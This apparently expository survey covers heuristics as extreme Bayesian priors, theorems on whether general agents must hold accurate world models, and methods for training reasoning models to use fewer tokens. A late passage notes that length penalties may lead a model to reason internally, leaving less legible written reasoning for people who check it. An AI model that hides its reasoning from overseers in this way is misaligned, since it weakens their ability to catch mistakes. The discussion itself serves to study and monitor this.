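Bayes' rule gives the smallest error in every row, and its error falls with every week of data, as Good's theorem implies. When records are short, ignoring the figures is more accurate than using their plain average, but only because the plain average gives noisy figures too much weight.

Good's theorem concerns what an agent expects, so it does not protect an agent whose prior, meaning its beliefs before seeing the data, is badly wrong. Suppose the chain thinks the differences between branches have a variance of 100 when the true variance is 1. After two weeks it multiplies the branch's average by 0.98, and its error is 1.92, compared with 1 if it had ignored the figures. Looking was still rational given its beliefs, because it expected the data to cut its error from 100 to about 2.

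### Heuristics as extreme priors

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love apply this reasoning to tallying and take-the-best. Ordinary regression behaves like a Bayesian agent that has no idea how large the weights on its cues might be, so it fits a small sample too closely. They give the agent a prior that each weight is probably close to zero, and tell it in advance which direction each cue points. Let η be how far from zero the agent expects a weight to be. When η is very large, the prior has almost no effect and the method is close to regression.

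As η shrinks, the prior gets stronger, the data have less influence, and the expected size of every weight approaches about 0.8η. The weights become tiny but equal, and because only their relative sizes matter when comparing two things, the agent just counts the cues on each side. Tallying is therefore the limit of Bayesian inference as the prior becomes infinitely strong. A second model learns the directions of the cues from the data and has a prior against using the correlations between them. At its limit, it makes the same choices as take-the-best if the agent follows the single strongest cue, and as tallying if the agent counts the cues.

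Parpart and colleagues ran both models on the 20 datasets from the earlier contest, with priors of many strengths. In all 20, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best, ahead of both regression and the heuristics, so giving cues less weight was better than discarding them. Regression also beat tallying when the agent knew the directions of the cues, which suggests that tallying had won earlier partly because regression got a direction wrong in a small sample. On the house-price data, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100.

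These simulations show that a better prior exists, but an agent must choose one before it knows which will predict best. Several of the 14 portfolio methods used Bayesian priors, and they did not reliably beat equal shares either. Parpart and colleagues also set aside limits on computation. They accept that the intermediate models may be intractable for a brain, which might use heuristics as an approximation that takes less computation. In that case, people would be giving up accuracy to save effort after all.

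### Matching the rule to the environment

Gigerenzer and Brighton had already accepted part of this argument. They cite ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, as a biased method that often beats an unbiased one. But they think the useful question is which environments suit a given rule, and they call this fit ecological rationality. In their view, every method that learns from limited data relies on some kind of pattern, and a mind does better with several specialised rules than with one flexible method.

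Mathematicians can sometimes prove which decision rule suits an environment. For example, if the best weights for three cues are 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so later cues can't override an earlier one. Take-the-best then makes the same choices as the best weighted sum. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern in 4 of the 20 datasets. When many useful cues have similar strength, counting them all works better than take-the-best.

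An agent still has to recognise which kind of environment it is in. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto tested whether people can learn this by asking them to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90% of the time for one group, and a weighted sum did so for the other. With feedback, the first group made more choices that matched take-the-best and the second group made fewer. People can therefore learn which rule to use, but they need data to learn it, and data are scarce in the cases where simple rules help most.

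The 20 datasets are also a narrow basis for a general claim about accuracy and effort, since the largest has only 395 objects. Regression is a weak baseline on datasets this small, and later methods start with much better priors. TabPFN, for instance, learned its prior from artificial tables and does well on small real ones, although learning that prior took a lot of computation.

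## When wider competence requires an accurate world model

A simple world model can be good enough for one goal but not for another, just as a simple rule can work well in one environment and badly in another. An agent with enough different goals might therefore need an accurate model, even if building one takes a lot of thinking and information. Researchers have tested this idea in simulations of evolution and proved versions of it for idealised agents.

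### Perception tuned to payoffs

In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue that evolution favours useful perceptions over true ones. They compare perception to a computer desktop. Dragging a blue icon from the corner of the screen to the bin deletes a file, although the file itself isn't blue or in the corner. In their view, even space, time and physical objects are features of the desktop and not of reality. They give the example of dragonflies, which find water for their eggs by looking for horizontally polarised light. Oil slicks and shiny tombstones reflect the same kind of light, so dragonflies also lay eggs there, and the eggs die.

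Their main evidence comes from simulations in which players with different ways of perceiving compete for resources. The payoff usually peaks at a moderate amount of a resource, as with water, where too little or too much can kill. Players that perceived the true amount routinely died out, even in more complex environments. Lowering players' payoffs according to the information and computation they used generally made accurate perceivers do worse. They had a chance only when the payoff rose or fell steadily with the amount.

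In one simulation, robots gathered cans from squares that held between 0 and 10 cans, and saw each square only as red or green. The payoffs for 0 to 10 cans were 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. The most successful robots had the most offspring, with small random changes. After 500 generations, the skilled robots all saw squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans in one colour and the rest in the other.

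### Models that predict only value

Researchers in reinforcement learning sometimes build models like this on purpose. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should model only what it needs for planning. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let v be a function that gives each state a score. For each state s, a model predicts

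E[r + γ v(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if it gets this quantity right for all of them. It can be wrong about everything else. Standard methods, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out, ignore how the agent will use the model and may therefore model irrelevant details.

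Grimm argues that this principle explains the success of several programs, including MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. MuZero's model predicts rewards, how good a position is and which moves are promising, but it doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like.

Such a model can fail when the agent considers a policy outside the set. Suppose a delivery robot takes a lift that stops at the second or third floor with equal probability, and earns 10 for leaving its parcel on either floor. A model that always predicts the second floor gives this policy the correct value. The robot could also carry an extra parcel, losing 4 wherever the lift stops and earning 20 if it stops at the third floor. This new policy is worth 10 + 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 16 on average, but under the model it is worth only 10 − 4 = 6. The robot therefore keeps its old policy, and because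 that policy always earns the predicted 10, the robot gets no evidence that the model is wrong.

Each policy or function added to the set can rule out some models. Once the set includes a function that scores the two floors differently, the model must predict the correct chance of reaching each floor. If the set includes every policy and every function, all of the model's transition probabilities must be correct.

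### Simulated animals with many goals

The robots gathering cans had only one goal. Suppose they also had a second goal, for which an empty square has a payoff of 10, a square with one can has a payoff of 9, and so on down to 0 for ten cans. The table shows the average payoff of squares in the colour that is better for each goal, if each number of cans is equally common.

| What the colours separate | Middling amounts pay most | Fewer cans pay more | Average |
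|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans from the rest | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 0–5 cans from 6–10 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 6.2 |

The colours that evolved for the first goal are useless for the second, because both colours yield 5 on average. A robot that spends equal time on the two goals does better with colours that track the number of cans.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested this idea by giving simulated agents more goals. Each agent saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as one of two colours. It knew its current goal and could adapt its choices to it, but could not change which colour it saw for each amount. A set of colours counted as truthful if one colour covered every amount below some threshold and the other covered every amount above it. About 99% of the possible sets were untruthful,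 so evolution started with a strong bias against truth. Berke and colleagues also excluded goals whose payoffs only rise or only fall as the amount increases, like the second goal in the table, because these automatically favour truthful colours.

After 1,500 generations, truthful colours were the most common in 8% of simulations with one goal, 12% with five goals and 97% with 2,000. The goals were random, so many were alike. When the researchers chose pairs of goals by how much their payoffs overlapped, truthful colours were the most common in every simulation with the most different pairs, in 91% with moderately different pairs and in about 10% with nearly identical ones. Two goals are enough to favour truthful colours if they differ sufficiently.

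The result depends on perception being inflexible. An agent would not need truthful colours if it could switch to a new set for each goal, or if it could perceive more separate features than it had goals. Payoffs must also be similar for similar amounts, since otherwise knowing the order of the amounts would not help. Berke and colleagues assumed that every set of colours is equally easy to implement, although they suspect a single threshold would be easier for a real animal.

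"Truthful" is a modest standard here because the agents had only two colours, however many goals they had. With 2,000 goals, 82% of agents split the amounts between the colours as evenly as possible, so they knew only whether an amount was in the upper or lower half. Having more goals changed only which distinction they made.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relies on a proof rather than on evolution. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), and where an agent can get from any state to any other. These transition probabilities are enough to simulate the world, so accurate estimates of them count as a world model. The agent always sees the current state, and its policy never chooses at random.

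A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

A researcher can estimate a probability from an agent's behaviour by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. A robot succeeds if it rings a bell and the door then opens at most k times in 25 pushes, or if it sounds a horn and the door then opens more than k times. Its first action shows which result it treats as more likely. If k is 6, the chance of at most 6 openings is 0.34, so a perfect robot sounds the horn. If k is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 0.51, so it rings the bell. The researcher sees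 the robot switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/25 = 0.28.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose the worse bet when the two are almost equal. With this door, it must switch at 7 or 8, so the estimate is 0.28 or 0.32. The researcher can reconstruct the whole world model from the robot's choices by repeating the test for every transition.

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. With the first action, 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. The paper's Theorem 1 guarantees that the estimate of any transition probability p is off by at most

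√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table shows this bound for n = 51 and δ = 0.1.

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.097 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 210% |

The bound is loose for the door, where the actual error is 0.02. The bound shrinks as goals get deeper, even for agents that often fail. An agent whose chance of achieving goals of depth 451 is only a tenth of the best possible has the same bound as the agent in the table.

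### Rare events and immediate goals

If the door opened on 1% of pushes, it would stay shut for all 25 pushes with probability 0.78. A perfect robot would then always bet on the lower number of openings, as it would if the door never opened. The same holds for any probability up to about 2.7%. To tell 1% from zero with these goals, the researcher would need at least 69 pushes, which means a depth of 139.

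Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may never learn some unlikely transitions if its goals have limited depth or it sometimes fails. This is a serious gap when a rare event does great harm, because the failure rate, like a network's average training loss, doesn't measure how much harm an error causes. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible events such as an explosion that destroys a plant. It therefore can't guarantee that a capable agent understands the accidents that matter most.

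An agent that pursues only immediate results need not know any of the probabilities. If one lever is more likely than another to turn on a lamp, the agent should pull it, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve in the next step, its policy sets no useful limits on the transition probabilities. They prove this by considering a world in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Goals of several steps are different because they require the agent to weigh chances against each other, as in the door test.

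They also tested a simplified version of their method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement and estimated the world model from each agent's choices. At a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them, but the method still worked. However, the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, not that training without one would produce it.

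The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities, but not that the agent uses its model to plan. The probabilities could also be reconstructed from an enormous table listing the right action for every goal. Competence at every goal also doesn't require full knowledge of causes. If two things always change in the same step, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which one causes the other. If someone interfered with one of them, though, the agent would need to know which one is the cause.

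### How far the assumptions can be relaxed

Real agents rarely see everything, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, but with a weaker guarantee. With 25 tries and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by 0.19 instead of 0.105. The failure rate also has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action in the door test, and then does as well as possible, always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing.

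Cifuentes finds the extension to hidden states counterintuitive because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals an agent must be good at. The original either-or goals cover all of the roughly 34 million possible sequences of outcomes from 25 pushes, but goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, a researcher can ask the robot to have the door either open on one push or stay shut for s pushes in a row. If the door has a 30% chance of opening on each push, a perfect robot bets on it staying shut when s is 3 (0.34 against 0.30) and on it opening when s is 4 (0.30 against 0.24).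 These two choices show that the probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

An agent still has to be competent at every goal in the set, which is hard because small errors add up. If its chance of success at each step is 1% lower than the best possible, its chance of completing 230 steps is less than a tenth of the best possible. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no fixed failure rate can hold at every depth for an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state. This makes Theorem 1 harder to apply to real agents with long-term goals, but doesn't contradict it, because the theorem sets a maximum depth.

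Lu and colleagues instead look for individual transitions that the agent must understand. If the agent has a failure rate of at most δ, below one half, on goals that test a single transition N times, the estimate is off by at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For N = 25 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.055 when p is 0.5, about half the error bound in Theorem 1. When p is 0.01, it is 0.025, slightly above the bound, so rare events remain a problem.

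The method needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass. An auditor can therefore use it to find where an agent's model is reliable, but not to learn about an unfamiliar world. In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at places that had passed, and the agent reached them by near-optimal routes. When they put a pen and paper at places that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. Since they chose the places using the true probabilities, the result illustrates the method more than it tests it.

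Where an agent performs badly, we can't tell from its behaviour what it knows. Lu and colleagues prove that one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The agent may also have a good model but plan badly.

All these proofs assume fixed transition probabilities, so they don't cover a world whose rules change over time. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They expect the limits on agents to be even tighter in more realistic worlds, where an agent can't see everything or where the next state depends on more than the current state and action.

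### What accuracy is worth to a general agent

In these theorems, the agent faces no penalty for using time or computation. The robot has unlimited time to push the door 25 times. In Cifuentes's proof for hidden states, the best policy after the first action is to wander at random until the agent returns to the right place. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result false.

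With such a charge, an agent may do better to accept a higher failure rate than to learn more. Suppose success in the door test earns a reward of 100. When k is 7, choosing the worse bet lowers the robot's expected reward by only 2.4, because the two bets are almost equally good. If the charge for learning the door's probability well enough to avoid this mistake is 20, the robot should not learn it for one goal. But once it has learned the probability, it can use it for every later goal that involves the door. Over nine such goals, the avoided losses add up to more than the charge. A wide range of goals therefore makes accuracy worthwhile where the goals depend on the same facts, but a fact that matters to only one of them may still not be worth learning.

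## Training reasoning models to think less

The robot in the door test had no limit on how long it could think and push. Language models also handle a wide range of tasks, but every word they write uses computation that someone pays for and makes the user wait longer. Developers have therefore begun to train them to reason briefly, using a number in the training program to set how much thinking counts against the model.

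### Why reasoning grows long

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with numerical answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are right, every attempt equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the model.

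This reward doesn't depend on how many tokens the model uses. Checking a result or trying another method makes a right answer a little more likely, so training encourages both, however long they take. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that reasoning grew longer as accuracy rose. Trained models also reason at length on problems that don't need it. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked a small reasoning model how much 1+1 is, and it wrote more than a page.

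### Putting a price on length

A length penalty lowers the training reward as reasoning gets longer. The simplest version gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts a fixed amount c for each token. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right if it answers at once, 70% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 80% after 4,000. The table shows its expected reward for three values of c.

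| Tokens of reasoning | c = 0 | c = 0.0001 | c = 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

With no penalty on tokens, the longest reasoning is best. At the middle penalty, the model should stop after 1,000 tokens, which lowers accuracy by 10 points and saves three-quarters of the tokens. At the highest penalty, it should guess. This is the same trade-off as in the value of computation, with the training reward in place of the agent's utility.

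A fixed penalty per token discourages serious attempts at hard problems. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens to reach a 30% chance of success, a serious attempt has an expected reward of −0.7 even at the middle penalty, so a model does better by guessing. Developers have therefore looked for ways to compare an attempt only with other attempts at the same problem.

The Kimi Team ranks attempts by length. If ℓ is the length of an attempt, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts at that problem, the attempt's length score is

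b = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

Attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens get a length bonus b of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A right answer gets b added to its usual reward. A wrong answer gets b only if b is negative, so a long wrong answer loses up to 0.5 and a short one loses nothing. On a problem that the model never solves, this favours giving up quickly. A short lucky guess would also get the full bonus, but the Kimi Team removed problems with easily guessed answers from the training set.

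Arora and Zanette give every wrong answer zero, whatever its length. A right answer earns

1 − α σ((ℓ − m) / s)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's right answers to that problem, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With α = 0.2, a right answer of average length earns 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95. Because α is below 1, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

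Arora and Zanette prove that this penalty doesn't reduce accuracy if training can set the probability of each response to each problem separately and every problem has at least one right response. The best policy then always gives the shortest right response. But real training adjusts a single network for all problems, so learning to answer easy problems briefly can also shorten its responses to hard ones.

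### Prices that adapt to the problem

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, tie the price to the model's success rate. If the model solves a share p of its K attempts at a problem, an attempt earns

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β × ℓ × max(p, 1/K)

With eight attempts, the penalty per token is eight times as large on a problem that the model always solves as on one that it never solves.

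Training may not apply the length penalty at the strength set in the formula. Many training methods divide each attempt's score by the standard deviation of the scores for that problem. Arora and Zanette considered a problem where every attempt is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest attempt is then α/2 above the average, and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the ratio is √3 whatever α is. A tiny penalty therefore favors short attempts as strongly as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this, reasoning shortened quickly and accuracy fell sharply, so they left the division out.

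This may explain how Xiang and colleagues cut token use by about half in 100 training steps with β set to 0.0000001. With that setting, a 10,000-token answer to a problem the model always solves loses only a thousandth of a point. But they used GRPO, which Arora and Zanette cite as a method that divides by the spread. If it did so here, it would also push towards shorter answers on problems the model never solves, which the formula was meant to prevent.

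Training can also fail because reasoning shortens too fast. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one team that limited its bonus for short answers to avoid a "length collapse" early in training, and another that adjusted the penalty according to the model's accuracy. Conversely, a model may rarely produce short attempts, which leaves few to reward. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) addresses this by cutting off some of the model's own reasoning partway, which provides short attempts to compare with long ones.

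### A length in the prompt

These penalties fix the trade-off during training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose it. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem, with a target t between 100 and 4,000, and rewarded

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × |t − ℓ|

Missing the target of t tokens by 1,000 in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. Training therefore rewards the model, L1-Exact, for padding its reasoning to reach the target even when it already has the answer. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a limit. A right answer gets a reward of 0.5 if it uses exactly t tokens, more if it uses fewer and less if it uses more.

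On maths problems, the average length of L1-Exact's answers was within about 3% of the target, although single answers typically missed it by 18%. On general-knowledge questions, the average was off by about 40%. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without a length target, mainly because of the hardest problems, and L1-Max matched that model. Training limited the comparison model to 4,000 tokens, whereas the original model's limit was 24,000. Aggarwal and Welleck expected L1 to match or even beat the original if L1's training also allowed longer answers.

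### Rewarding the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, base the reward on how much the reasoning helped:

log P(right answer given question and reasoning) − log P(right answer given question) − γ × ℓ

where the probabilities are the model's own. If reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, it gains 1.39. If it raises it from 0.9 to 0.99, it gains only 0.10, so it has to be much shorter to be worthwhile. The researchers generated four chains of reasoning for each question, discarded those that scored below the question's average, and trained the model on the rest.

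Russell and Wefald's agent has to estimate the value of a computation before running it. When a reasoning model is being trained, the developer knows the right answer and measures that value afterwards, and the model has to learn to recognise similar cases in advance.

### What the shorter models lost

The table compares results against a baseline, which is STaR for De Sabbata and colleagues and the original reasoning model for the others. STaR trains a model on its own correct reasoning, regardless of length.

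| Method | Model size (parameters) | Test | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1 | 7 billion | MATH, a set of competition problems | 30% | −1 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 7 billion | AIME 2024, a harder competition | 36% | −2 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Three maths tests | About 50% | Little change |
| De Sabbata and colleagues | 3 billion | Science, common sense, maths and logic | 23% | +2.7 |
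| De Sabbata and colleagues | 8 billion | Science, common sense, maths and logic | 32% | +1.6 |

The savings are large and consistent, but the changes in accuracy are harder to interpret. The accuracy gains that De Sabbata and colleagues found are within the margins of error. Xiang and colleagues stopped every model after at most 4,096 tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette started from used about 14,000 on a typical AIME problem. A test with such a low limit can't show whether the model trained to think less fails on problems that the original would have solved with more tokens.

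Token use fell most on easy problems. With α = 0.2, Arora and Zanette's model used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school word problems and 22% fewer on AIME than a model trained the same way without a penalty. Accuracy fell much further at α = 0.4.

Other methods have reduced accuracy more on hard problems. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, tested several on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 50% of the problems unaided. It solved 40% with TokenSkip, which cut its tokens by 47%, and 43% with CoT-Valve. A 32-billion-parameter model fell from 60% to 50% with TokenSkip and 53% with CoT-Valve. The competition has only 30 problems, so each drop is two or three problems, but accuracy fell in all four cases.

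Wen and colleagues left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a smaller model to supervise it. After each paragraph, the supervisor lets the reasoning continue, asks for a more concise version, tells the model to skip ahead or makes it conclude. Averaged over four tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.0% with 47% fewer tokens. On the 32-billion-parameter model, which was not used in training the supervisor, accuracy barely changed, from 62.3% to 62.1%, with 46% fewer tokens.

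### The fewest tokens a problem needs

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how much models can shorten their reasoning before they start to fail. They gave five models 31 different instructions for reasoning more briefly on maths questions. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy |
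|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 10 | 42% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Use only numbers or equations | 222 | 79% |
| Respond in Chinese | 326 | 75% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |

For most instructions, accuracy depended mainly on length and much less on the style of the reasoning. To explain this, Lee and colleagues propose that each question has a "token complexity", τ, for a given model, and that the model answers correctly if and only if it uses at least τ tokens. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every instruction that led it to write more than about 53 tokens, and wrong with nearly all the rest.

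Across models and tests, a threshold for each question correctly classified 90% to 97% of answers as right or wrong. This overstates the evidence, because the researchers chose each threshold to fit the same answers it then classified. A question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, fits some threshold perfectly. The experiments also covered only maths, and the models were not trained to produce long reasoning.

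If the thresholds are real, they set a minimum for token use. Suppose three questions need 20, 100 and 400 tokens. A model that gave each question only the tokens it needed could answer all three with an average of 173, while one that gave every question the same length would need 400 for each. With an average budget of 40 tokens, the model should answer the two easier questions and skip the third. Lee and colleagues estimate that ideal reasoning could be between 2.6 and 11.2 times shorter than step-by-step reasoning with no loss of accuracy, whereas prompting a model to be concise made its reasoning at most 1.5 times shorter. They came close to the ideal only by using a perfect checker, which made the model reason at length when its quick answer was wrong.

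The minimum number of tokens depends on the model as well as the question. On grade-school problems, it averaged 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, although both models got at least 95% right. Training may also lower it. L1-Max, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 46% on four maths tests with about 720 tokens per answer, while the ordinary language model it was developed from averaged 41% with slightly more tokens.

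### Effort settings in 2026

The main commercial models let users choose how much reasoning to pay for. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes a reasoning effort setting and says that the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level. OpenAI lists values from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's range as "low" to "max". The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra default to "medium".

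Anthropic's models have a similar setting. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the default is "high" on most of them and "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. At "low", Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at "max" its reasoning has no length limit. With adaptive thinking, Claude decides for each request whether to reason at all. Adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1, and users control only how deeply the model thinks.

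L1's target is a number of tokens, while an effort level is "soft guidance", according to *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude on AWS. The model can therefore use more tokens on a hard request than on an easy one, but users can't tell in advance how many a request will use.

### What models learn from a length penalty

A model can shorten its reasoning by leaving out steps it doesn't need, by guessing, or by doing some of the work without writing it down. All three earn the same reward if the answer is right, so accuracy and token counts alone don't always show which has happened.

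On easy problems, the training seems to have removed unnecessary reasoning. A model that uses 77% fewer tokens on word problems with similar accuracy was mostly repeating itself before. L1-Max also outperformed an ordinary model at the same length, which suggests that it learned to use its tokens better.

We have more reason to suspect guessing on hard problems. Aggarwal and Welleck counted the words in L1's reasoning that signal self-correction and checking, and found them about twice as common, relative to length, in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512. A check usually confirms an answer that was already right, so its average value is low and a penalty will tend to remove it. But checks matter most when the model has started badly. Oh and Gobet cite an estimate that committing early to a poor line of reasoning lowers models' accuracy by about 20%, and that models seldom recover.

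Developers can discourage guessing by changing the reward for wrong answers. The survey describes Autothink, a method that gives wrong answers more reward the longer they are. Wen and colleagues penalise all wrong answers equally, so a quick wrong answer has no advantage over a slow one.

None of these rewards requires the model to state its confidence. In the earlier example, a model facing the highest penalty should answer at once and be right 40% of the time, and it would earn nothing extra for reporting that 40% chance. Whether a penalty makes a model overconfident depends on whether its stated confidence falls along with its effort. To find out, a developer would have to ask for a probability with each answer and check, before and after adding the penalty, whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The formula used by De Sabbata and colleagues comes closest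 to rewarding good probabilities, because it depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

A penalty on tokens also ignores the computation a network does internally to produce each token, so the network saves tokens by not writing down any step it can do internally. People who check a model's reasoning for mistakes would then see less of it. What remains may also be harder to read, since GPT-4o lost only two points of accuracy when it dropped proper grammar and used a third of the tokens.

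There are limits to how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten. GPT-4o's accuracy almost halved when it gave only the final answer, and *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) notes that models typically do worse on complex problems when they skip reasoning. But a penalty on length, applied over a long training run, could shift these limits. Developers could watch for this by tracking how much written reasoning changes the probability of the right answer, which De Sabbata and colleagues use as a reward. If that difference shrinks while accuracy on hard problems holds up, the model is probably doing more of its reasoning internally.

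### Who pays for the thinking

Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter loses points for slow thinking because the next letter arrives before it has finished. This loss comes from the sorter's environment and is the same whether or not a designer writes it into a formula. By contrast, the developer imposes a length penalty only during training. After that, the user pays for the tokens and waits for them, while the model keeps the behavior it learned under the penalty.

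These habits suit the user only if the training penalty per token matches the token's price relative to the value of a correct answer. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, or 5 cents for 1,000. For a user who pays this rate, a penalty of 0.0001 per token is right if a correct answer is worth 50 cents, and the model in the earlier example should stop after 1,000 tokens. If a correct answer is worth $100, the model should continue, because the next 3,000 tokens cost 15 cents and add 10 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $10. A model that still stops at 1,000 tokens is thinking too little for this user, although it is doing exactly what its training rewarded. Users can correct some of this with effort settings if they know that the question is important and that more thought would help.

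An agent can also have its own reason to think less, even without a penalty on tokens. If it has a fixed number of tokens for a whole project, it can't use the tokens from one step on the rest, and it may run out before it finishes. A developer who trains it on complete projects under such a limit doesn't need to guess how much to penalize each token, because wasteful thinking already lowers the chance of success. The agent can then learn to use more tokens on the steps that matter most, but only for projects and limits like those in its training.

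## Whether reasoning models spend thought where it pays

A length penalty or an effort setting affects how much a model thinks overall, but the model still determines which problems get the tokens and when to stop. A good metareasoner would give its next thousand tokens to the question they would help most, and would stop once the benefit of further thought no longer justified the tokens it used. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how close reasoning models come to this standard.

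### One budget for a whole exam

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions. The prompt showed every question with its point value, stated one token budget for the whole exam, and told the model to maximise its total score. The model could answer the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. The researchers tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3) and previews of the larger DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

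They then split each model's reasoning by question. The first three rows of the table show how strongly the number of tokens spent on a question correlated with its position, difficulty and value. A question counts as attempted if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or came back to it.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
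| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Questions attempted (five smaller models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Questions attempted when told to plan (same models) | 89% | 73% | 54% |
| Score compared with an equal split of the budget | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

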